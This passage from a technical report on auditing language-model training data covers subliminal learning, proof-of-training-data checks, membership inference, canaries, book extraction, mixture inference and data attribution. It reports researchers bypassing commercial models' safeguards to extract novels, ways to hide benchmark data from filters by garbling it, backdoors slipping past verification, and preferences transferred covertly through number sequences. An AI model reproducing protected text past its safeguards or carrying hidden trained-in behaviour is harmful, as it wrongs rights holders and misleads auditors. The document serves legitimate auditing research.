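Inspectors who can read every training example may still miss the side effects of training on them. In Ye and colleagues' trials, people given datasets of sentences predicted these effects only slightly better than chance. Data without sentences can offer even fewer clues. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pick up a liking for an animal by training only on numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning.

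Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment to find out when it works. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 replies that contained only three-digit numbers and separators. They fine-tuned another copy, the student, on these replies, leaving out the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

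Before this training, an open-weight Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with Qwen's default system prompt, a short text placed before every conversation that tells the model its name. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%.

The effect depended heavily on using the same prompt in training and testing. The table shows the share of answers mentioning wolves for students whose training differed only in the prompt.

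| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The test prompt seems to shift the share by itself, so the fair comparison is within each column. Students trained with a named prompt strongly favoured wolves only when tested with that same prompt. Without any prompt, the transfer was slight.

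The method of fine-tuning mattered as well. The researchers used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W*₀ is a table of original weights, the fine-tuned model uses

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables, α sets the strength of the change, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the change can be. With the Qwen prompt, the wolf preference didn't transfer at rank 2. It peaked at rank 32 and had nearly gone by rank 512, where the student mentioned wolves in 10.3% of its answers. Other animals peaked at other ranks, and dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They also failed to produce it in Llama 3.1.

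Nief and colleagues think that a small addition can't reproduce the teacher's habits with numbers alone, so it learns a shortcut that also transfers the teacher's preference for an animal. The shortcut depends mostly on the name in the prompt. Most of the effect remained when they switched the addition on only where the model processed the word "Qwen".

These limits make subliminal learning a poor explanation for a pretrained model's behaviour, since developers train all the weights during pretraining. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student also had to start from the same model or very similar ones. The risk is more realistic in fine-tuning services, where companies may well use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them, so it is unclear whether the explanation based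 on LoRA applies there.

An inspector who read 10,000 strings of numbers generated by a model instructed to love wolves could not tell that they had any connection to wolves. Seeing the data would still help a little, because each training example includes the system prompt, and an auditor who tested the student model trained on this data with a different prompt would probably notice nothing. A record of how the data was made would help much more, because anyone who knew about the instruction to love wolves would know what to test for. The dataset doesn't contain that instruction, but developers who train on text from other models could keep the instructions that produced it.

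### Checking that the data shown is the data used

An inspector also has to know that the dataset the developer shows is the one the model was trained on. A developer could remove embarrassing parts before the inspection, or add documents to make the data look more balanced. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives a trusted verifier the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.

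The verifier picks two consecutive checkpoints, loads the earlier one, trains it on the data the developer says came next, and compares the result with the later one. The two will not be identical, because hardware introduces small random differences. So the verifier divides the distance between them by the distance the weights moved during that segment, and accepts the segment if the ratio is small. A large ratio means something other than the declared data and settings produced the later checkpoint.

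Rerunning every segment amounts to training the model again. Choi and colleagues therefore rerun only a few suspicious segments, which they look for with tests that need less compute. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that an earlier version of the method also amounts to retraining. The paper proposes a public trust to hold training data, which would use that version to check that a developer had trained on the trust's data and nothing else.

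The researchers' main test relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, an advantage that fades as training continues. The verifier takes the model's average loss on text held out of training and subtracts its loss on a training example. If the developer's account is true, the difference should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on that example. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped the data, the jump will be missing or weaker. The researchers saw the expected pattern in a small GPT-2 model they trained themselves. They also saw it in Pythia models, using the data order EleutherAI published, and it was clearer in a model with 1 billion weights than in one with 70 million.

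Testing 1% of the examples in each segment and checking the order of the data costs about 1.3% as much as the original training. At the estimated $2.75 million for training the larger Olmo 3 model, that would be about $36,000. The GPT-2 model had 18 segments, so each rerun of a segment would add 5% to 6% of the training cost. If a developer had hidden extra data in half of the segments, rerunning three at random would catch it about 90% of the time, for a sixth of the cost of full retraining.

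A determined cheat might instead look for a different dataset that leads to the same final weights. To prevent this, the developer has to generate the starting weights and the order of the data from a code computed from the dataset. Changing a single character of the data would then change the whole order, and the checkpoints would no longer match it. The developer has to do this before training begins, so it can't protect against false accounts of models that already exist.

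The researchers tried several kinds of cheating on the GPT-2 model. Splicing together two training runs caused a sudden jump in the weights. Secretly adding data to one segment did not show up in the memory test, because the verifier can't test for undisclosed documents. But the added data made the weights move further than usual in that segment, whether the researchers added 50% more web text or 5% program code, and a rerun confirmed that something was wrong.

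The verifier needs confidential data and hardware similar to the developer's, so few auditors could do this alone. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun a segment on its own machines and save checkpoints closer together, so that the verifier could check a smaller piece. All of this involves some training, but it starts from a checkpoint rather than from scratch, except in the first segment.

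The method can show that a declared dataset is broadly the one a developer used, but it can't yet rule out small omissions. The researchers say it would not catch copyright violations or a backdoor inserted with a little extra data. A few thousand medical examination questions would be just as easy to hide. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data as it trains, and nobody can fix the order in advance.

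## Inferring the training data from the finished model

Developers can withhold their training data, but a released model still carries some of the data's effects in its weights. Several methods try to infer the data from those effects. All of them need something besides the model, usually a text to test or the base model (the weights before fine-tuning).

| Method | What an investigator needs | What it can reveal | Where researchers have shown it |
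|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The candidate text and usually token probabilities; the strongest version also needs many similar models | Whether the text was in the training data | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Planted canaries | A random text published before training, and token probabilities | Whether the developer trained on the page that carried it | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
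| Extraction | Part of the candidate text to start from, and a full copy to check against | Whether the model can reproduce the text | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Tokenizer analysis | The tokenizer's merge list and samples of each language | Language shares in the tokenizer's own training data | Tokenizers only |
| Mixture recovery from weights | Base and fine-tuned weights, and labelled samples of each kind of data | The share of each kind | Fine-tuning only |
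| Gradient matching | Base and fine-tuned weights, and a pool of public text | Substitute data with a similar effect | Fine-tuning only |
| Activation differences | Base and fine-tuned weights, and any ordinary text | The subject of the fine-tuning | Fine-tuning only |

### Membership inference

A language model usually predicts a text better if it has trained on it, and membership inference tests for this advantage. The simplest version uses the model's loss on a text *x* of *n* tokens:

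ℓ(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens)

If the model's loss on a text is below some threshold, the investigator concludes that the text was in the training data. But some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. A standard legal disclaimer may have a lower loss than a poem the model trained on, even if that exact disclaimer was never in the data. Corrections that take little compute include subtracting another model's loss on the same text, dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, and averaging the loss over only the least likely tokens, since an unfamiliar text should contain a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability.

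A better correction is to compare the loss with what it would be for the same text in models that did and did not train on it. The investigator trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of text, so that about half of them train on any given *x*. This gives one distribution of losses for models that trained on *x* and another for models that did not. The test statistic is the ratio

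Λ(*x*) = *p*(ℓ(*x*) | *x* in the data) / *p*(ℓ(*x*) | *x* not in the data)

where ℓ(*x*) is the loss of the model under investigation. A ratio above 1 favours membership, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested membership inference on a far larger scale than earlier work. They trained over 4,000 models of up to about 1 billion weights on parts of C4, a cleaned web corpus, and used 128 reference models for each attack. They report the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. When they trained models in the usual way, with a single pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights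 and 0.553 for the largest. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

Repetition makes training texts easier to detect. In one run, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. Texts that appeared late in training were also easier to detect, and longer texts often were too. A developer who repeats benchmark questions near the end of training is therefore easier to catch than one whose crawler picked them up once at the start.

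The test's result for any single text is unstable. For many members, the test had close to a 50% chance of identifying them correctly, and the result could change with the random seed that set the order of training. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives two reasons for the difficulty. One pass over a huge dataset leaves little trace of each document, and members are hard to distinguish from non-members because a document outside the data often shares passages with documents inside it.

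Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. Today's models are much larger and train on much more text per weight, so the bound may not apply to them. Enlarging the model with the dataset fixed made training data easier to detect, but the extra text probably makes it harder.

This version of the test still requires training from scratch, because the investigator has to train the reference models. The investigator also needs to know enough about the target's architecture and data to make the reference models similar to it. At the estimated $2.75 million for the larger Olmo 3 model, 128 reference models of the same size would cost about $350 million.

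### Why early results looked better

Some papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 for attacks that used much less compute and no reference models. To measure an attack's success, researchers need some texts they know were in the training data and some they know were not. For models with secret training data, they typically took older texts as members and texts written after the model's training as non-members. WikiMIA, a popular test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events from 2023 onwards.

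An attack can do well on such a set by telling old text from new. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how easy this is in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They built classifiers that never use the model, and these beat the best published attack on all eight test sets in the paper, five of which appear here.

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Classifier that ignores the model |
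|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (passages from books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |

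The methods were crude. On WikiMIA, finding the latest date mentioned in each passage caught 52.3% of members, and a classifier that counted words caught more. For the arXiv papers, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if everything it cited came from before 2022. Shrinking the gap to a month did not fully solve the problem. Papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a marker from a conference template.

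This shows that the published attacks' scores are no evidence that the attacks detect membership, though they still might. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) checked more directly. It treated Wikipedia text that the developer had held out of training as the suspected training data, and compared it with Wikipedia text from after 2023. A leading attack still separated the two, although the model had trained on neither.

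### Training the model to reveal its data

The attacks described so far leave the model unchanged. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) instead train a copy of the model to reproduce the candidate texts and see where it succeeds. They call this the Active Data Reconstruction Attack (ADRA).

The investigator gives the model the first part of each candidate text and has it write several continuations, typically 32. Reinforcement learning then rewards continuations that resemble the real ending or any of seven decoys, most of them endings of other candidates. After 30 to 200 training steps, the investigator measures how closely the model reproduces each real ending. The idea is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, so it should bring out partly memorized text without teaching the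 model much that is new. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model all the candidates, whether or not they were in its original training data, and it made detection worse in the researchers' trial.

A variant called ADRA+ also uses the model's token probabilities to decide how often to reward the real ending. It beat earlier methods on most of the test sets, but the size of its scores depends heavily on how those sets were built:

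| Candidates | Members and non-members | ADRA+ (AUC) | Best earlier method (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers, Olmo 3 7B | Papers up to April 2023; papers released after 2025 | 0.924 | 0.815 |
| AIME problems, fine-tuned Tülu 2 7B | Problems from 2021–2024; problems from 2025 | 0.859 | 0.783 |
| BookMIA, Llama 2 7B | Older books; books from 2023 onwards | 0.784 | 0.736 |
| Olympiad problems, fine-tuned Tülu 2 7B | A random split | 0.705 | 0.703 |
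| WikiMIA-2024 Hard, Qwen2 7B | Earlier and later versions of the same articles | 0.606 | 0.543 |

The three highest scores come from the sets where members and non-members differ most in date. On BookMIA, ADRA+ scored well below the 0.914 that Das and colleagues got without consulting a model, although their classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples. The random split of olympiad problems is the fairest comparison, and there ADRA+ only matched an older method that subtracts the base model's loss. ADRA+ is still useful when nobody has released the base model, which the older method needs. The samples were also small, with at most 64 members in each run for the sets in this table.

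ADRA did best, with an AUC of 0.984, at detecting whether a Qwen model had trained on particular reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1. But the comparison texts, which the Qwen model had not trained on, were Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers to the same questions, so ADRA could have succeeded by recognising DeepSeek-R1's style. Recognising the style would be enough for a company that suspects a rival of training on its model's answers, but it would not show that the rival had used any particular answer.

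ADRA requires the model's weights and ran on a machine with eight high-end processors. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that needs only text from the model, so an auditor can run it on a closed model. The auditor supplies the start of a document, collects many continuations, and counts the word sequences they share with the real ending. Yin and colleagues ran a generalised version of this test, which scored 0.736 on BookMIA but only 0.543 on the harder Wikipedia set.

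### How many accusations would be right

Even a test with a low false-positive rate can be wrong more often than right, because most documents an auditor might check are not members. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 documents were in the training data, and that the test catches 5% of members while flagging 1% of non-members. It will flag 50 members and 90 non-members, so only about 36% of its flags will be right. In general, if a share π of the candidates are members, the test catches a share *t* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

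share of flags that are right = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. But half of all the candidate texts were in the training data. If only one in ten had been, the same attack would have been right about 22% of the time.

An auditor who uses this formula has to know the false-positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can know this rate for a large model with undisclosed training data. The rate depends on how the model would have scored the document if the developer had left it out, and finding that out would mean retraining the model. Later documents are a poor substitute, for the reasons Das and colleagues found. Even documents from the same period may not work, because other people may have quoted or discussed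 the published one.

### Planted canaries

The same paper recommends that owners of data plant random text, called a canary, before they publish. For example, an examination board could make up 1,000 random codes, pick one at random to publish alongside its practice questions on the web, and keep the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the board would measure the model's loss on all 1,000 codes. If the developer did not train on the page, the published code is no different from the others and has a one in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The board therefore knows the false-positive rate without training any model or knowing anything else about the data.

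A canary only works if someone plants it in advance, so it can't settle arguments about text already on the web. A negative result is also weak evidence that the model didn't train on the questions, because the model may not memorize a code that appeared only once in training, or the developer may have used a copy with the code removed. The board could make detection more likely by printing the code on many pages. The board also needs the model's token probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide.

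The paper accepts two other kinds of proof. One is to watermark the data by building secret random choices into the text. The other is to get the model to reproduce a substantial part of the data.

For a large collection, such as a benchmark, *LLM Dataset Inference* proposes combining weak evidence from many documents instead of judging each one. Suppose the scores of members and non-members each follow a bell curve, and the AUC for a single question is only 0.55. The two average scores then differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. With 500 independent questions of each kind, that difference is about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

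The hospital's auditor might be able to use this, because examination boards usually hold unpublished questions. A fair comparison would need unpublished questions on the same subjects, by the same authors and from the same period as the published ones. If the board had chosen at random which questions to publish, the comparison would be about as sound as a test using a canary.

### Getting the model to reproduce the text

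Extraction is the most direct evidence that a model trained on a text, since a model is unlikely to produce a chapter of a novel by coincidence. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues measured how much of various books they could recover from open-weight models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Llama 3.1 70B was at least 50% likely to do so for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. But most of the models the researchers tested had memorised little of most books.

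Companies add safeguards meant to stop their products from reproducing training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports attempts on four commercial models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel in long, nearly exact passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 reproduced text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then reproduced as much as 95.8% of a book, while GPT-4.1 reproduced about 4% before refusing to continue. The researchers chose different settings for each model to recover as much as possible, so the percentages do not fairly rank the models by how much they had memorised.

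Failing to extract a text from a model is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract 713 training texts that their membership test had ranked highly, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Text that appears rarely in the training data is also harder to extract. A famous novel appears on the web in many copies and thousands of quotations, whereas a patient's record or a new exam question may appear only once.

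A successful completion can also mislead, especially a short one. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025). For each model, they collected 50-token passages whose second half the model could reproduce exactly when given the first. They found 175,813 such passages for the largest model. They then deleted the collected passages from the data and trained new models from scratch on the rest.

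When the researchers deleted only exact copies, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. When they deleted everything that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models could still complete about 1%. For every completed passage they looked up, the researchers found near-copies that the filter had missed, such as a quotation with different punctuation. The few passages that models could complete even after the strictest filter were mostly patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no passage that a model had come up with creatively.

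*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on an Olmo 2 model with 1 billion weights and also found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate. A model's ability to complete 25 tokens of a licence is no evidence of which copy the developer used.

These findings hardly weaken the evidence from whole books. A model that reproduces most of a novel must have trained on most of its words in some form. Extraction can't show whether the developer used the novel itself, a pirated copy or many long quotations, a difference that might matter in court. An investigator needs the developer's records or a search of its data to find out.

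Liu and colleagues also show that someone could deliberately hide a text from such a search. They took texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen, and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In some versions they replaced many of the tokens with random ones, and in others they randomly switched letters between upper and lower case. After a little fine-tuning on only the garbled versions, models could write out the original. Even a model with half a billion weights did so when half of the tokens were random. A developer could use this method to train on a benchmark without triggering filters like the K2 Team's, which look for runs of eight shared tokens, though an inspector who read the garbled data might notice something odd.

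### Working out the mixture

An auditor may care less about individual texts than about the kinds of data a developer used. Tokenizers reveal some of this, and companies often publish them even when they keep the model closed. Most language models use byte-pair encoding tokenizers. Training one starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair into a new token, and the tokenizer keeps an ordered list of these merges. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) shows how to use that list to recover the proportions of different languages in the tokenizer's training data.

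Suppose the training text is a mix of English, with share α, and Russian, with share 1 − α. An investigator takes samples of both languages and finds that a certain English pair occurs 30 times per 1,000 tokens of English, while two Russian pairs occur 50 and 20 times per 1,000 tokens of Russian. If the tokenizer merged the more common Russian pair first, then the English one, then the other Russian one, the shares must satisfy

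50(1 − α) ≥ 30α ≥ 20(1 − α)

so English made up between 40% and 62.5% of the text. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, each of which gives further inequalities, and together they can narrow the shares to a small range. The investigator needs representative samples of every language and has to repeat the earlier merges on them before counting each new pair.

The method recovered the proportions with high precision for tokenizers whose training data the researchers knew. When applied to commercial tokenizers, it estimated that GPT-4o's was trained on 39% non-English text and Mistral Nemo's on 47%, and that those of GPT-3.5 and an earlier Claude were trained on about 60% program code.

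These are shares of the text that trained the tokenizer, which may differ a lot from the text that trained the model. The researchers found that Meta had extended GPT-3.5's tokenizer for Llama 3 mainly to cover other languages, which they estimated at 48% of the tokenizer's data. Meta reports that multilingual text made up 8% of the pretraining data for Llama 3.1, which uses the same tokenizer. Someone who applied the method to Olmo 3 would learn about OpenAI's data, because the Olmo team adapted an OpenAI tokenizer.

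A model's weights depend on its training data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate what mixture of data a developer used for fine-tuning. An investigator needs the base model, the fine-tuned model, and labelled samples of each kind of data that might be in the mixture.

1. It creates a series of imaginary checkpoints between the base weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁. In the simplest version, these lie on a straight line: θₜ = (1 − αₜ)θ₀ + αₜθ₁, with αₜ rising from near 0 to near 1.
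2. At each checkpoint, it calculates how training on each sample would change the weights, and how far that change would move them towards θ₁. If business news pulls the model strongly in that direction and sports news does not, the developer probably used more business news. The method averages these scores for each kind of data.
3. It converts the averages into shares, either with a fixed formula or with a small neural network. To train the network, the investigator fine-tunes the base model many times on known mixtures.

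The neural network's average error in each share was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, two small, old language models. An error of 0.046 means a share of 30% might be estimated as roughly 25% or 35%. Guessing equal shares gave an error of 0.154. A simpler method, which counts the samples that the fine-tuned model predicts noticeably better than the base model, gave 0.063 for BERT and 0.141 for GPT-2.

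The estimate is quite good for BERT and rough for GPT-2. When the mixture had ten topics, the error for GPT-2 was 0.064, barely better than the 0.069 from assuming equal shares. Without the neural network, the average error for BERT was 0.086, worse than with the simpler method. The imaginary checkpoints did at least as well as real ones, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because real training is noisier than a smooth path between two points. An investigator may therefore lose little by not having the developer's checkpoints.

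The test conditions also favoured the method. The "kinds" of data were the categories of a labelled dataset, such as news topics or star ratings in reviews. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, which the models typically trained on nine times, and the investigator could draw samples from the same dataset. Commercial post-training combines many sources in several stages, and Huang and colleagues have not tried the method on anything like it. The method is even less suited to pretraining. The "base" there is a set of random weights, which developers rarely publish, and a straight line from those weights to the finished model would probably be a poor guide to what happened over trillions of tokens.

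### Finding data with the same effect

Someone who wants to reproduce a fine-tuned model may be content with different data that does the same job. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search a pool of public text for it. If θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, they want a set of texts *B* that maximises

Σ (for *x* in *B*) −∇ℓ(*x*; θ₀) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

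The term −∇ℓ(*x*; θ₀) is the direction in which a small training step on *x* would move the base model. Multiplying it by θ₁ − θ₀ measures how much of that movement is towards the fine-tuned model. The highest-scoring texts tend to be very similar, so the method adds texts one at a time and takes account of those already chosen. To save computation, it uses only the gradient of the model's last layer, in compressed form. For text classification, the fine-tuned model supplies the labels.

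In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories. They then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new copy of GPT-2 on them. This copy classified 80% of news stories correctly, compared with 65% for a copy trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the true data. In another test, they used a Llama model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on documents from MSMARCO, a collection of web pages. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Perplexity was 2.3 with the selected text, compared with 3.3 with random text and 2.0 with the true data.

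The method did less well on other tasks. In sorting encyclopaedia articles into 14 categories, accuracy rose from 40% to 60%, but the true data gave 88%. With film reviews, where guessing is right half the time, it rose from 55% to 64%, but the true data gave 81%. Accuracy also depends heavily on the pool from which passages are chosen. In one comparison on the encyclopaedia task, passages from Wikipedia gave 59%, while passages from film reviews gave 11%. An investigator who doesn't know what data the developer used would not know which pool to search.

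It is also unclear how much the gradients contribute. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, simply picking the texts that the model found most predictable gave a perplexity of 2.63, compared with 2.61 for the full method. The gap was wider for the larger model (2.76 compared with 2.30).

The selected text was a substitute for the training data and did not resemble it closely. In the Llama tests, it was hardly any closer in meaning to the true data than random text. When the researchers put some of the true data into the pool, the method worked better as the proportion of true data rose, which suggests that it could help locate a public dataset a developer had used. Like any substitute dataset, the selection can't show whether a particular item was in the original. The tests covered only fine-tuning, on 10,000 short texts each.

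### Reading the subject of fine-tuning

Someone auditing a fine-tuned model may have no candidate texts to test. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to get a first clue. The method is to run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The paper reports that the average difference over the first few tokens reflects the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding an enlarged version of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it writes makes it produce text similar in format and content to its fine-tuning data.

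The method was tested on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game. A language model acting as an auditor identified the subject of the fine-tuning much better using the method than by chatting with the models. The method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but its advantage over WARP and gradient matching is that it doesn't require a suspicion about what the developer did.

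The traces probably come from overfitting to one narrow subject. They largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Companies post-train general assistants on many subjects at once, so an auditor is unlikely to see the subject of any one dataset as clearly.

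## Estimating the influence of training data without retraining

Suppose the hospital's auditor learns that the model trained on some of the examination questions. The hospital will want to know how much those questions raised the model's score. Leaked questions can raise a score by many points or, as with GSM8K in Olmo 3, have no measurable effect. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without the questions. Data attribution methods try to estimate the result without retraining.

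### Two meanings of influence

The influence of training data is how a model would have differed if it had been trained without that data. Training runs can differ even on the same data, so *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes two effects of removing data. The first is the average change in score over many newly trained models. The second is how much one particular model's score would have changed if the random seed, the order of the data and everything else in training had stayed the same.

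Suppose that removing the examination questions from the training data would lower the score by 6 points under one random seed, 1 under another and 2 under a third. The average influence is 3 points, but if the developer used the first seed, the questions added 6 points to the model the hospital is considering. The hospital's auditor wants to know about that 6-point effect, while a developer deciding whether to filter such questions out of the next model's data should care more about the 3-point average.

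Most attribution methods estimate the average. Let *f* be the score of a newly trained model, *f̂* the method's prediction and E[*f*] the average score over many reruns. The expected squared error of the prediction is

(*f̂* − E[*f*])² + E[(*f* − E[*f*])²]

A better method can shrink the first term. The second term is the scatter among reruns, which no method can predict from the data. It disappears if we ask about a single run with every source of randomness fixed. A method that worked perfectly for single runs could also give the average by repeating the calculation for many seeds, but a method that gives only the average can't recover what happened in one run.

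### The influence function

Most attribution methods start from an old statistical tool called the influence function. Give each training example *i* a weight *w*ᵢ that multiplies its loss during training. (These are weights on the data, separate from the model's own.) Ordinary training sets every *w*ᵢ to 1, and removing an example sets its weight to 0. The score is then a function *f*(*w*), and a straight-line approximation around ordinary training gives

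*f*(*w*) ≈ *f*(all ones) + Σ (∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ)(*w*ᵢ − 1)

The slope ∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ, called the influence function, measures how the score responds to a tiny change in the weight of example *i*. Multiplying the slope by −1 gives an estimate of the effect of removing the example.

The influence estimate is easy to check on a model with one parameter θ, trained to minimise Σ *w*ᵢ(θ − *x*ᵢ)². The best θ is the weighted mean of the data, so training on 2, 4 and 9, each with weight 1, gives 5. The slope of θ with respect to an example's weight is (*x*ᵢ − θ) divided by the total weight, which for the 9 is (9 − 5)/3, or about 1.33. Removing the 9 reduces its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated new θ is 5 − 1.33, or about 3.67, whereas retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3.

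The estimate has the right sign but is too small. As the weight of the 9 falls from 1 to 0, the total weight falls from 3 to 2, so each further reduction has a larger effect. The slope rises from 1.33 to 3, but the linear estimate uses 1.33 throughout. With *n* examples, the estimated change is (θ − *x*ᵢ)/*n* and the true change is (θ − *x*ᵢ)/(*n* − 1). The estimate is therefore two thirds of the true change with three examples and 99.9% of it with a thousand. Removing a large share of the data at once makes the error large again.

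A model with many weights needs a more general formula. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the usual one for the influence of a training document *d* on a query *q*, which is a piece of text whose loss someone wants to explain:

influence ≈ ∇ℓ(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*d*)

The rightmost term, ∇ℓ(*d*), describes how *d* pushes on the model's weights during training. *H* describes how sharply the total training loss curves, and multiplying by the inverse of *H* turns the push into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat. Multiplying by ∇ℓ(*q*) then estimates how much *d* lowered the loss on the query.

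The formula works well for convex problems such as linear regression, where the training loss has one lowest point and training reaches it. But a deep network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching one. *H* is also far too large to compute. For a model with 7 billion weights, it has 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns.

Even the slope may predict poorly, because in many standard training procedures a slightly larger change in an example's weight can have a very different effect, which a straight line can't capture. Ilyas and Engstrom note that developers can often make a procedure smooth enough for the slope to be useful, though finding the right adjustment can take work.

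The slope also measures something different from what people want to know. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing a document, slightly changing its weight and replacing a whole mixture are different interventions, so an estimate for one doesn't justify a conclusion about another.

### The main methods

**Datamodels** estimate influence with a regression instead of the influence function. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a regression that predicts a model's output from the list of examples it trained on. Each coefficient estimates the average influence of one example. The Olmo team used much the same method to choose its data mixture, but with whole sources in place of single examples. *Datamodels* (2022) tests the approach on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.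 For new subsets, the regression's predictions almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 models trained on each subset. The method requires training many models first, but researchers can then predict the effect of any new subset with little computation.

TRAK computes a gradient for every training example and every query, then compresses each gradient, which may have billions of entries, into a short list of numbers using random projections. It corrects for curvature, compares the compressed gradients, and averages the results over several trained models or checkpoints.

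**EK-FAC** stays closer to the original formula but simplifies *H*. It treats each layer separately and builds that layer's curvature from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It needs only the final model and the data.

**TrackStar** also compares compressed gradients from a finished model, and uses those gradients to estimate the curvature. Its developers designed it for pretraining data.

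MAGIC computes the slope exactly for the training run that took place. It works backwards from the finished model through every training step, calculating how the weights on that step's examples affected the update and how the update affected the final result. Adding these contributions gives each training example's influence on one query.

| Method | Access to training data | Gradients | Models or checkpoints | Retraining | Kind of influence |
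|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Yes | No | None from the developer | Many models on random subsets | Average |
| TRAK | Yes | Yes | Several models or checkpoints | None, if those already exist | Average |
| EK-FAC | Yes | Yes | Final model | None | Average |
| TrackStar | Yes | Yes | Final model | None | Average |
| MAGIC | Yes, in the original order | Yes, through the whole run | The state of training at each step | A replay of the run for each query | This run |

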